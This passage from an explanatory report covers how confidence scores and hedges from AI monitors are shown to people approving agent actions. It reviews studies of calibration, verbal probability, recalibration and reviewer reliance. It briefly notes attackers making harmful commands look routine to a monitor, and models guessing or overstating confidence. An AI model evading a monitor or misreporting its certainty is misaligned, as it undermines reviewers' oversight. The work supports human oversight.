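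The numerical ranges helped people understand the likelihoods but not the confidence levels. People did not adjust the width of their own estimates correctly, and their decisions did not properly reflect the analyst's confidence. In a third experiment, with 510 people, explaining the source of the analyst's uncertainty brought approvals more into line with the confidence level. This partly supports the British practice of adding a written reason, such as "file not opened".

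One difficulty is that "confidence" has several meanings. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports a survey in which officials from the National War College used three conceptions of confidence at once. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell which one the analyst had in mind.

People do not treat confidence and likelihood as identical. In experiments reported in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, participants completed sentences that began with a statement of one or the other. Confidence statements tended to prompt thoughts about what somebody knows, and likelihood statements thoughts about chance. Readers may therefore sense the difference without knowing how it should affect a decision.

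### The power-circuit experiments

In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) varied likelihood and confidence together and gave people a decision whose best answer could be calculated. Their 923 participants, all members of the public, each played an electricity grid operator in an area at risk of wildfire. A chart showed the wind speed over the past hour and a forecast for the next hour. If the wind went above 50 miles an hour, a live circuit might start a fire. Participants chose whether to switch the circuit off.

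A correct choice earned 5 cents, switching off always cost 2 cents, and leaving the circuit on in dangerous wind lost 10 cents. If p is the chance of dangerous wind, the average payoffs in cents are

- switching off: 5p − 2
- leaving it on: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

Switching the circuit off pays better when the risk, p, is above 35%, so a participant should leave it on at 25% and switch it off at 50% or 75%.

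In the first experiment, 296 people each judged 36 forecasts. Some forecasts came with a line saying that expert forecasters had high or low confidence in them, and others had no such line. An earlier study by Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, had already shown that such labels affect decisions, and the new experiment showed that the effect depends on the risk. Compared with no label, "low confidence" had these effects:

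| Risk of dangerous wind | Choice that pays better | Change in the odds of switching off | Average cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Leave on | Up 84% | 2 cents |
| 50% | Switch off | Down 26% | 3 cents |
| 75% | Switch off | Down 42% | 8 cents |

A 42% cut in the odds sounds somewhat larger than it is. If 80% of people would switch off without a label, 70% would still switch off with one. But at all three levels the label moved people towards the choice that paid less. "High confidence" made little difference except at a 95% risk, where it increased switch-offs.

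People may be sensibly discounting weak evidence, or they may be confusing confidence with likelihood. Switch-offs rose at a 25% risk, so people weren't simply reading "low confidence" as "less likely", which would have reduced switch-offs at every level. They weren't just playing safe either, because switch-offs didn't also rise at 50% and 75%.

Discounting explains more of the pattern. As in Jackisch's method, low confidence would keep readers closer to what they believed before they saw the forecast. Suppose a reader first puts the risk at 50% and then moves halfway to the forecast. A forecast of 25% becomes 37.5%, just above the 35% threshold, so switching off is now the right choice. A forecast of 75% becomes 62.5%, still far above the threshold, so the decision should stay the same.

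A reader would need a prior belief below 35% to justify leaving the circuit on at 50% or 75%, but above 35% to justify switching it off at 25%, so no single prior belief can justify both changes. A group of people with different prior beliefs could produce the pattern, with some changing their minds at 25% and others at 50% or 75%. Many people may also have no strict threshold and switch off more often as the risk seems higher. Discounting the forecast towards the middle would then make their choices less consistent at both ends. The researchers offer a similar explanation, that low confidence made people less sure how to respond to the forecast.

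So the effect is probably a crude discount, sensible in direction but badly matched to the decision. The discount also had no basis in this experiment's outcomes, because the researchers set them to match the displayed risks. They leave open how much expert confidence should rationally change such a choice. Participants could not wait or look for better data, and low confidence ought to matter most when those options are available.

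The next two experiments replaced "absent" with "medium" confidence and tried visual versions of the labels, including blurred or transparent symbols and a traffic-light colour scheme. Most of the visual versions worked about as well as text. Medium confidence did not consistently produce different decisions from high confidence, so a third level may add clutter without helping. Participants associated the traffic-light colours with danger as well as uncertainty. On an approval prompt, reviewers could easily mistake a red mark meaning "weak evidence" for one meaning "dangerous action".

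These participants had no time limit but worked fairly quickly. The median person finished the first survey in under 14 minutes, including the instructions, which leaves less than 23 seconds for each decision. Real operators may respond differently, since in earlier research with a similar task, experienced grid operators accepted much less risk than the public.

The drop in switch-offs at a 75% risk is the most troubling result for a reviewer, because a confidence label could lead people to allow actions that are probably harmful. A developer can discount the score in software so that reviewers don't have to. If a monitor scores some actions at 75% from the file name alone, but only 40 in 100 of those actions have proved harmful, the prompt should show "40 of the last 100 like this were harmful".

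## How well language models state their own confidence

A prompt can show "40 of the last 100 like this were harmful" only if the monitor has sorted its cases by some score. If the monitor is a language model, a developer can get that score in four main ways.

### Four ways to get a score

The quickest way to get a confidence score is to read the model's token probabilities, which takes almost no extra time. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a developer asks, "Is this action harmful? Answer yes or no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20. If we ignore all other tokens, the score for "harmful" is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%. However, companies that sell access to leading models often withhold these probabilities, as Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) point out in *Internal, Verbalised,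 and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. The method also works less well for free text, where a low probability may only mean that the model could have worded the same answer differently.

The second way is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If seven runs out of ten call the action harmful, the score is 70%. Ten runs can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk, which matters when the decision threshold is 2%. A model that repeats the same mistake in every run gets a score of 100%.

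Developers can also ask the model how sure it is, in words or as a percentage. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) also ask the model how uncertain it is about the probability it gives, which is close to asking for analytic confidence as well as likelihood.

The last way is to train the model to report its confidence. The developer does the repeated sampling in advance, then trains the model to express the result in a single answer.

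| Method | Extra cost per decision | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Often unavailable for commercial models |
| Agreement across ten answers | About nine more answers | Expensive, and coarse for small risks |
| Asking the model | A few more words | Often badly calibrated |
| Training the model to report | A few more words | Hours of preparation, and access to the model's weights |

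Agreement is the only one of the four that isn't ready as soon as the model has answered. But the ten runs can happen at the same time, and the reviewer's few seconds start only when the prompt appears. A system can finish sampling before it shows the prompt, unless the action is urgent or the agent proposes so many actions that sampling costs too much.

### Which score is best calibrated?

Terranova and colleagues compared token probabilities, agreement across ten answers, hedging words and stated percentages. They tested 23 fairly small models, all with publicly available weights, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Their main measure was the expected calibration error, which groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

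error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 20 are right. Its accuracy is 75% on the first group, 15 points below its stated confidence, and 50% on the second, which matches its stated confidence. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

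Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement, hedging words and stated percentages. The percentages were mostly multiples of five. Models sometimes expressed confidence below 25%, which makes little sense for the best of four options. Asking for a hedge also seemed to disturb the token probabilities. Their calibration error was 0.11 when the model only had to pick an option, and 0.28 when it also had to express its confidence in words.

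*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 80 models, found instead that hedging words did better than both token probabilities and stated percentages. The type of question may explain some of the disagreement. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options for a few models, hedging words did slightly better than token probabilities, with an error of 0.49 against 0.54. Both results are very poor, since an error of 0.49 means confidence was off by 49 points on average. A yes-or-no monitor is closer to the multiple-choice test, which favours using token probabilities where the developer can get them.

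### Do models use probability words as people do?

Hedging words help a reviewer only if the model and the reviewer give them similar meanings. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024, since published in *npj Complexity*) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people's readings of some English probability words but not others. The models also diverged from people when the prompt involved gendered roles or a Chinese context.

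Newer models do better. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions of probability, and compared their answers with Mosteller and Youtz's review of 20 studies of human readers. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people.

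Models gave slightly higher numbers than people for most of the other expressions too. A monitor that describes a 30% risk as "unlikely" may therefore lead the reviewer to think the risk is lower than 30%. The gap between models and people was about two points wider for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was off by 15 points, and the tiny GPT-5.4 nano by 27, slightly worse than the 25 points a model would be off by if it always answered "50". A developer who wants a small model as a monitor because it is fast and cheap should first check that it can use these phrases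 consistently.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict these results in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They built a lookup table of 115 expressions from earlier psychology studies, with an average of 336 human ratings each. They used it to convert models' hedges into numbers and checked whether higher numbers went with correct answers. The numbers predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, GPT-4o's hedges on school maths problems had an AUROC of 0.41, so its more confidently worded answers were slightly less likely to be correct.

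Next they replaced the human values with values fitted to each model's own record, choosing the numbers that best predicted whether its answers were right. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions:

| Phrase | Human ratings | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

The 0% for "likely" is hard to believe as a general rule, and 300 training questions from each dataset are few for fitting so many phrases. But the table and the August study can both be right, because Petridis and colleagues asked what the words mean, while Duan and colleagues measured how well the words predicted correct answers. GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, can give a sensible number for "very likely" when asked and still attach the phrase to answers that are often wrong.

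A monitor may also have to put into words a probability that another program calculated. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on this task. Each model saw 100 risk estimates for an event such as a flood or an allergic reaction, and chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood and one of seven for the uncertainty. The score, from 0 to 1, measured whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers and penalized models for phrases they never used.

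GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", much as US intelligence reports tend to default to "moderate" confidence. Giving the models the summary statistics directly did not help.

The uncertainty scores are probably too low. Even in the least certain cases, the estimates had a standard deviation of no more than about 7 percentage points, so a model could lose marks for never choosing "completely uncertain" even when that was reasonable. When the researchers instead scored the models against the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

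The two studies also suggest opposite biases. Petridis and colleagues' results suggest that a model's phrase will sound less likely to a reader than the number behind it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that all nine models tended to choose phrases that overstated the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only one point on average. The first study asked models for numbers, while the second asked mostly small models for words, so the bias may depend on the task and the model. If the software already has the number, showing it avoids the problem.

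Monitors also interpret hedges, such as an agent's report that a file is "probably a duplicate". *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) tested how ten models estimate a speaker's confidence from the speaker's words. According to a description of the results by Petridis and colleagues, models gave higher confidence estimates for the same phrase when they had independent reason to believe the statement, and this bias was much larger than in people. A monitor that already rates the file as a likely duplicate could therefore treat the agent's cautious "probably" as strong confirmation.

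### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Sometimes a model lacks the information to give any useful estimate, and the right answer is "I don't know". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines or answers only partly.

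At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of guessing, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Other leading models guess much more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. The September and November rates aren't strictly comparable, because the firm updated the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy.

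A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Those wrong answers were roughly 69% of the questions it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate, but only about a quarter of the answers it gave. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and under 5% wrong, so around 7% of its answers were wrong.

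Fable 5.1 therefore knew more, but Carbon's individual answers were more reliable. Carbon's behaviour is probably more useful in a monitor, because the system can send unanswered cases for a fuller check. But answering trivia is very different from judging an agent's actions, and a low rate doesn't show that a model's percentages are calibrated when it does answer.

### Training a model to hedge

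Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, tried to make a model's wording match the consistency of its answers. They asked a model each of 5,654 factual questions ten times and measured how often each answer agreed with the others. They then added a phrase to each answer to reflect its level of agreement, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%, and trained the model on the reworded answers.

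For each answer, their measure of faithfulness is

faithfulness = 1 − |how certain the answer sounds − how consistently the model gives it|

If a model states an answer as certain but gives a compatible answer only 40% of the time, that answer's faithfulness score is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. The researchers averaged these scores so that answers at every level of consistency counted equally. A model whose wording is unrelated to its consistency scores about 0.5.

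The largest of the three models they trained, OLMo2 13B, improved substantially:

| Version | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to hedge | 0.58 |
| Trained, phrase added at the end | 0.73 |
| Trained, phrase worked into the answer | 0.78 |
| Trained to predict a number | 0.81 |

The gains carried over to two other sets of questions. The numerical version scored 0.78 on both, and the best verbal version scored 0.76 and 0.77. For the numerical version, the researchers added a small component that calculated a number from the model's internal representation of the question and answer. The model didn't write this number in its answers as a percentage, but a developer could show it on a screen as a score.

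Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training one model took about two and a half hours on a single high-end chip. After that, each answer needs only one run. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

Faithful wording can still mislead, because if a model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, the faithful phrase is "certain". The trained wording can also be very strange. A typical answer was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", which offers a name and rejects it in the same sentence. The phrase for the lowest level of agreement was "impossible", and the best verbal version used it for about a third of its answers. A hurried reviewer who read "it is impossible that this upload is harmful" would take it as firm reassurance, when it would mean that the model had hardly ever concluded the upload was harmful.

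### Other languages

Most of this research is in English. Terranova and colleagues found that models were better calibrated in English than in German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese or Hindi. Calibration was also worse in French, but that difference could be due to chance. Models also answered more questions correctly in English, but language was still associated with calibration after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

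Readers of different languages also interpret hedges differently. The researchers showed native speakers answers with hedges that GPT-5 mini had written in their language, and asked how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was right. Japanese readers rated the most confident expressions lower than other readers did, while Italian and Hindi readers rated the least confident ones higher. Each language had only seven to ten usable annotators, and some of the differences may come from awkward wording, because native speakers had not checked all of the hedges beforehand. Still, a developer who translates a prompt shouldn't assume that the hedges will convey the same level of confidence.

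### Recalibrating the score before anyone sees it

A poorly calibrated score can still be useful if it ranks cases well. Developers can record past scores alongside what turned out to be true and use that record to convert each new score into a better probability.

One method, temperature scaling, makes all the scores less extreme or all of them more extreme. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen to fit past outcomes. With a constant of 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so a score of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes 81%, or odds of about 4.4 to 1. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function to past outcomes and requires only that a higher raw score never produce a lower probability.

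Duan and colleagues tried temperature scaling and isotonic regression on GPT-4o's answers to maths and medical questions. Their fitted phrases had an average calibration error of 0.131, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.036 and isotonic regression to 0.028. Isotonic regression also cut the error of a measure based on disagreement between repeated answers from 0.672 to 0.050, and all seven methods in the comparison had errors below 0.06 after it was applied.

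When a good record of past scores and outcomes exists, developers can choose a score mainly for its speed and discrimination, and correct its calibration afterwards. Recalibration can't improve discrimination much, because it leaves cases in essentially the same order.

These results came from testing on more questions of the same kinds, and the same model can need a very different correction on other questions. Before recalibration, the fitted phrases had an error of 0.05 on one set of maths problems and 0.22 on another. Ulmer and colleagues found calibration errors of up to 44% in commercial models as the conversational context varied. In some cases the models' confident and cautious wording matched correctness perfectly, while in others confident answers were wrong more often than cautious ones. A correction learned from the first kind of case would make calibration worse in the second.

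A change in the base rate alone is easier to handle. Suppose half the actions in a test set are harmful, and 90 of every 100 actions with a certain score prove harmful, so recalibration correctly turns that score into 90%. If only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful in ordinary work, Bayes' rule reduces the odds from 9:1 to 9:999, and the same score should become about 0.9%. A developer who knows the new base rate can make this adjustment without collecting new outcomes, as long as harmful and harmless actions each get the same spread of scores as before.

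That condition fails if a new agent behaves differently or an attacker learns to make harmful commands look routine. The developer then needs many new outcomes. When Duan and colleagues fitted their phrases to 100 answers, the AUROC was about 0.52, barely better than guessing, and with 500 it was about 0.60. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 will probably contain no harmful ones.

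## Experiments that show people an AI system's confidence

A well-calibrated score is useful to a reviewer only if it leads to better decisions. Researchers usually test this with an experimental design from studies of advice-taking. A participant answers a question, sees an AI system's answer, and answers again. Some participants also see how confident the system is, and the researchers compare the two groups' final answers.

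If people answer once before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can measure how much the advice changed their answer. If a person first guesses 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50, the weight they gave the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. Many experiments skip the first answer because their questions are too hard for people to attempt alone. They instead measure agreement, which is how often the final answer matches the AI's. Some of that agreement would have happened anyway, so a group that never sees the AI's advice is a useful comparison.

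For a yes-or-no question, agreement and accuracy are related by

accuracy = q × A_right + (1 − q) × (1 − A_wrong)

where q is the share of the AI's answers that are right, and A_right and A_wrong are how often people agree with its right and wrong answers. Overreliance is A_wrong, and underreliance is 1 − A_right. Suppose a warning reduces both kinds of agreement by 10 points. If the AI is right half the time, accuracy stays exactly the same. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accuracy falls by 8 points. A drop in agreement is therefore not an improvement in itself.

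### Calibrated scores and random hedges

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, asked 445 people to classify individuals from short descriptions, such as by predicting whether a student would pass a class. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw the prediction's probability. The prediction alone improved accuracy a lot. Adding the probability improved it a little more, though the gain was only just statistically significant, and people did not take longer to answer.

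A second experiment with 600 people compared a needle on a scale with a plot of dots, and a single probability with a spread of probabilities. Neither choice made a significant difference to accuracy.

The researchers used the right answers to check their uncertainty estimates before showing them to anyone, which a deployed system cannot do. They found that predictions with low Brier scores were usually correct, but this was almost guaranteed, because a probability on the correct side of 50% always has a Brier score below 0.25. Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the probabilities did better than the AI, probably because they had no information that it lacked.

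*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges that gave no information about whether an answer was right. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For two of those groups, a random half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

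| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 48% |

Participants' overall accuracy was 64% with an AI that never hedged, 68% with impersonal hedges and 73% with first-person hedges. Only the improvement with first-person hedges was statistically significant, though the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other. The impersonal hedge had the larger effect where it appeared. Participants who saw first-person hedges did better overall partly because they were also more careful with answers that had no hedge.

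Random hedges helped because the AI was right only half the time and people could search the web instead. Those without the AI nearly always did, and they had the highest accuracy, at 74%. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, the impersonal hedge would lower accuracy once the AI was right more than about 56% of the time. For an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about 9 points.

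Small changes in wording can also greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". A developer would probably not expect replacing "pretty sure" with "pretty confident" to make a difference. The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences mean little.

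### What people infer from wording and length

Language models usually explain their answers, and people judge an answer partly by how the explanation sounds. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information is lost this way. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

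Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them judge the answers. The average AUROC was 0.54 after long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and 0.57 after a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The difference could be due to chance. A hurried reviewer may therefore lose very little by skipping the explanation, at least on subjects they know nothing about.

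The improvement from matching the wording to the model's confidence came from a simulation. Participants saw confident, middling and doubtful explanations regardless of the model's internal confidence, and the researchers then kept only the judgements for which the wording happened to match that confidence. No participant used a system whose wording was consistently trustworthy, and people who did might learn to rely on it more.

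Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also answered the questions themselves. Matched wording did not improve their answers. It could show them that the model's answer was doubtful, but not which of the other three was correct. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

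### Marking the answer, the steps or the words

One score for a whole answer can hide which part is uncertain. A monitor might have high confidence that an agent is uploading a file but low confidence about whether the file is secret. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether marking uncertainty in smaller parts of an answer helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

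One group saw the answers alone. A second saw a bar with a single uncertainty score, which the model had reported itself. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw individual words shaded in red, with darker shades for words to which the model had given lower token probabilities.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference |
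|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, but by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. None of the displays improved accuracy. The single score looks worse than showing nothing, but that difference could be due to chance.

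The extra agreement may have come from the unshaded words, which could look as if somebody had checked them. Token probabilities don't justify that impression, because a model can assign high probabilities to the wording of a false statement. Participants were divided about the shading, and some said it directed them to the parts they needed to verify.

People who saw the step-by-step scores, by contrast, followed links and searched the web less often than people who saw no uncertainty information, yet they were less confident in their final answers. One participant skipped verification because the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The size of the drop in link clicks is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. The paper reports that this group clicked links on 32% of questions overall, but on 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, which cannot average to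 32%.

This is a reason to be cautious about putting detailed breakdowns in an approval prompt. The scores in a diagram of the monitor's reasoning all come from the same model, so the diagram is not an independent check, though it may feel like one. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail, though, because the displays also differed in how they looked and where their scores came from. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since each level of detail needs its own method.

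### Percentages, labels and sentences

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of formats, with 5,151 American users of AI. Each saw one chatbot answer about a physics problem, the dose of a blood pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with a sentence about confidence, or nothing extra.

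On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low-confidence averaged 3.62. The size of this gap did not depend reliably on the format. People rated even the low-confidence answers as more accurate than not. Whether an answer was right made a similarly small difference until the researchers revealed which answers were correct. After that, people's trust depended mainly on correctness, and the format no longer had an effect.

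Before that, people who saw labels trusted the chatbot slightly more than people who saw percentages. This comparison combines high and low confidence, and right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show that labels are better. Participants rated sources with a confidence sentence highest for giving them enough information to judge the answer. But the researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to correctness, so participants could feel well informed when they weren't. Some read "Plant experts agree" above the wrong advice to water a snake plant every day.

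Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. A message such as "40 of the last 100 like this were harmful" is harder to misread in these ways.

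The experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot, which participants had to view for at least 30 seconds. Nobody had to act on the answer, so the results can't show which format leads to better decisions.

### Who decides where the hedge goes

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* compared hedges based on the right answers with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, whereas Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random. In its puzzle game, a human helper who can see a target pattern describes a piece, and an AI worker chooses from 24 pieces that the helper can't see. The 210 participants took the helper's role in recorded games. After each of the AI's moves, they could accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction.

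Each participant was in one of five groups, and all the groups judged the same recorded moves. One group saw the AI's original message, which was often vague. A second group also saw a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. Two more groups saw that description with hedges on some moves. The last group saw the original message and the AI's board.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
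|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description, hedges placed using the right answers | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Description, hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 9.9 points |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.7 points |

For the first kind of hedge, the researchers looked up which moves were wrong and added an expression of doubt to about half of them, but to none of the right moves. A real system couldn't do this, because it would already have to know which of its moves were wrong.

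For the second kind, they separately asked the model, GPT-4.1, how likely each piece was to be the one the helper meant. They then calculated the entropy of its answer, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero if the model puts all its probability on one piece, and ln 4 (about 1.39) if it splits the probability equally among four. The researchers added a hedge whenever the entropy was above 1.34, a cut-off they chose so that the model would hedge about as often as it made mistakes.

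These hedges appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of them were warranted. About 64% of the moves in the study were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well. The model's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.65 across a larger set of moves, but only 0.5, no better than chance, on the moves in this study. The comparison therefore shows how much perfectly placed hedges help, and that nearly random ones help little. Hedges from a model with a moderately good signal would probably fall in between.

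People also accepted right moves less often when the model hedged them, 49% of the time instead of 87%. Acceptance of wrong moves that the model failed to hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance. Both comparisons involve few moves, so the figures are rough.

The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors partly because of look-alike pieces. Adding pieces similar to the target raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely raised the entropy. The model often shifted probability to a single wrong piece instead of spreading it across the candidates. A monitor could similarly confuse two folders with similar names, one private and one public, and report almost no uncertainty.

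The finding about the precise description is the most practical one for approval prompts. The description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones almost unchanged, even though it didn't state the AI's confidence. The helper knew which piece they had asked for, so they could spot many mistakes from a clear account of what the AI had done. Users of an AI agent also know what they asked it to do.

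### Noisy data and missing knowledge

An AI system's prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is partly random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the system has too little data or has not learned enough (epistemic uncertainty). *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) examined how people use AI advice under each kind. One experiment presented the uncertainty as coming from a single source, and the other showed both kinds together.

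In a separate experiment, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Those who were shown uncertainty from either noisy data or missing knowledge relied on the AI less than those who were shown none, and noisy data reduced reliance more than missing knowledge did.

Human review may help more when the AI lacks knowledge than when the data are noisy. A person looking at the same noisy data can't remove the noise either, so the AI's estimate may still be the best available. But a person may be able to supply knowledge the AI lacks. For example, if a monitor hasn't opened a file, the reviewer can open it. Even after both have read the file, some doubt may remain about whether anyone will misuse it, and rereading won't reduce that doubt.

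### Why the results conflict

Confidence can improve an answer only if people have something better to do when it is low. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of the questions where it is confident and 60% of those where it is doubtful, with equal numbers of each. The reader can follow it every time, or follow it only when it is confident and otherwise rely on their own judgement:

| Reader's own accuracy on the doubtful questions | Always follow the AI | Follow it only when confident |
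|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 70% |
| 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 75% | 85% |

The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study fit the first row. They understood the model's doubt better when its wording matched that doubt, but they knew too little to use the information. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a similar result from Zhang and colleagues in 2020. Confidence scores made people more likely to accept the AI's confident recommendations than its doubtful ones, but decisions did not improve because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. The puzzle helpers were closer to the last row, since they knew what they had asked for.

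The participants in Marusich and colleagues' study also had no extra knowledge, but the probabilities helped them a little. They had often been less accurate than the AI, so they could improve by following it more consistently. Better confidence information can therefore raise accuracy by making people defer to the AI more, although most designers of human review don't intend this.

How well the AI's expressed doubt tracks its accuracy matters just as much. If the AI is equally accurate whether or not it sounds doubtful, its hedges can only make people more or less cautious overall. More caution helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment because the AI was right only half the time and the web was more reliable. Villavicencio and colleagues used similar questions and an equally accurate AI, but they deliberately did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, which they suspect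 were often overconfident. Their questions were also hard enough that one participant who reported checking carefully got only half right.

Reviewers of AI agents can stop an action without knowing the right answer, which isn't an option for people answering quiz questions. If a monitor is 90% sure that an upload is safe, a reviewer who stops anything with more than a 2% chance of being unsafe should stop it, even if they know nothing more than the monitor. With a quiz answer, 90% would be a good reason to agree. Accuracy on quiz questions may therefore understate the value of a good confidence score, although the power-circuit experiments suggest that people adjust only crudely when one kind of error is worse than another.

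## Showing alternative answers and hypotheses

If a monitor rates an upload as 90% likely to be an approved release, there is a 10% chance that it is something else, such as a harmless duplicate or a leak of customer data. The reviewer should treat those two possibilities very differently, but the score doesn't distinguish between them.

A single answer can anchor people, keeping their judgement close to the first answer they see. Naming an alternative may counter this by giving them a second possibility to compare with the evidence.

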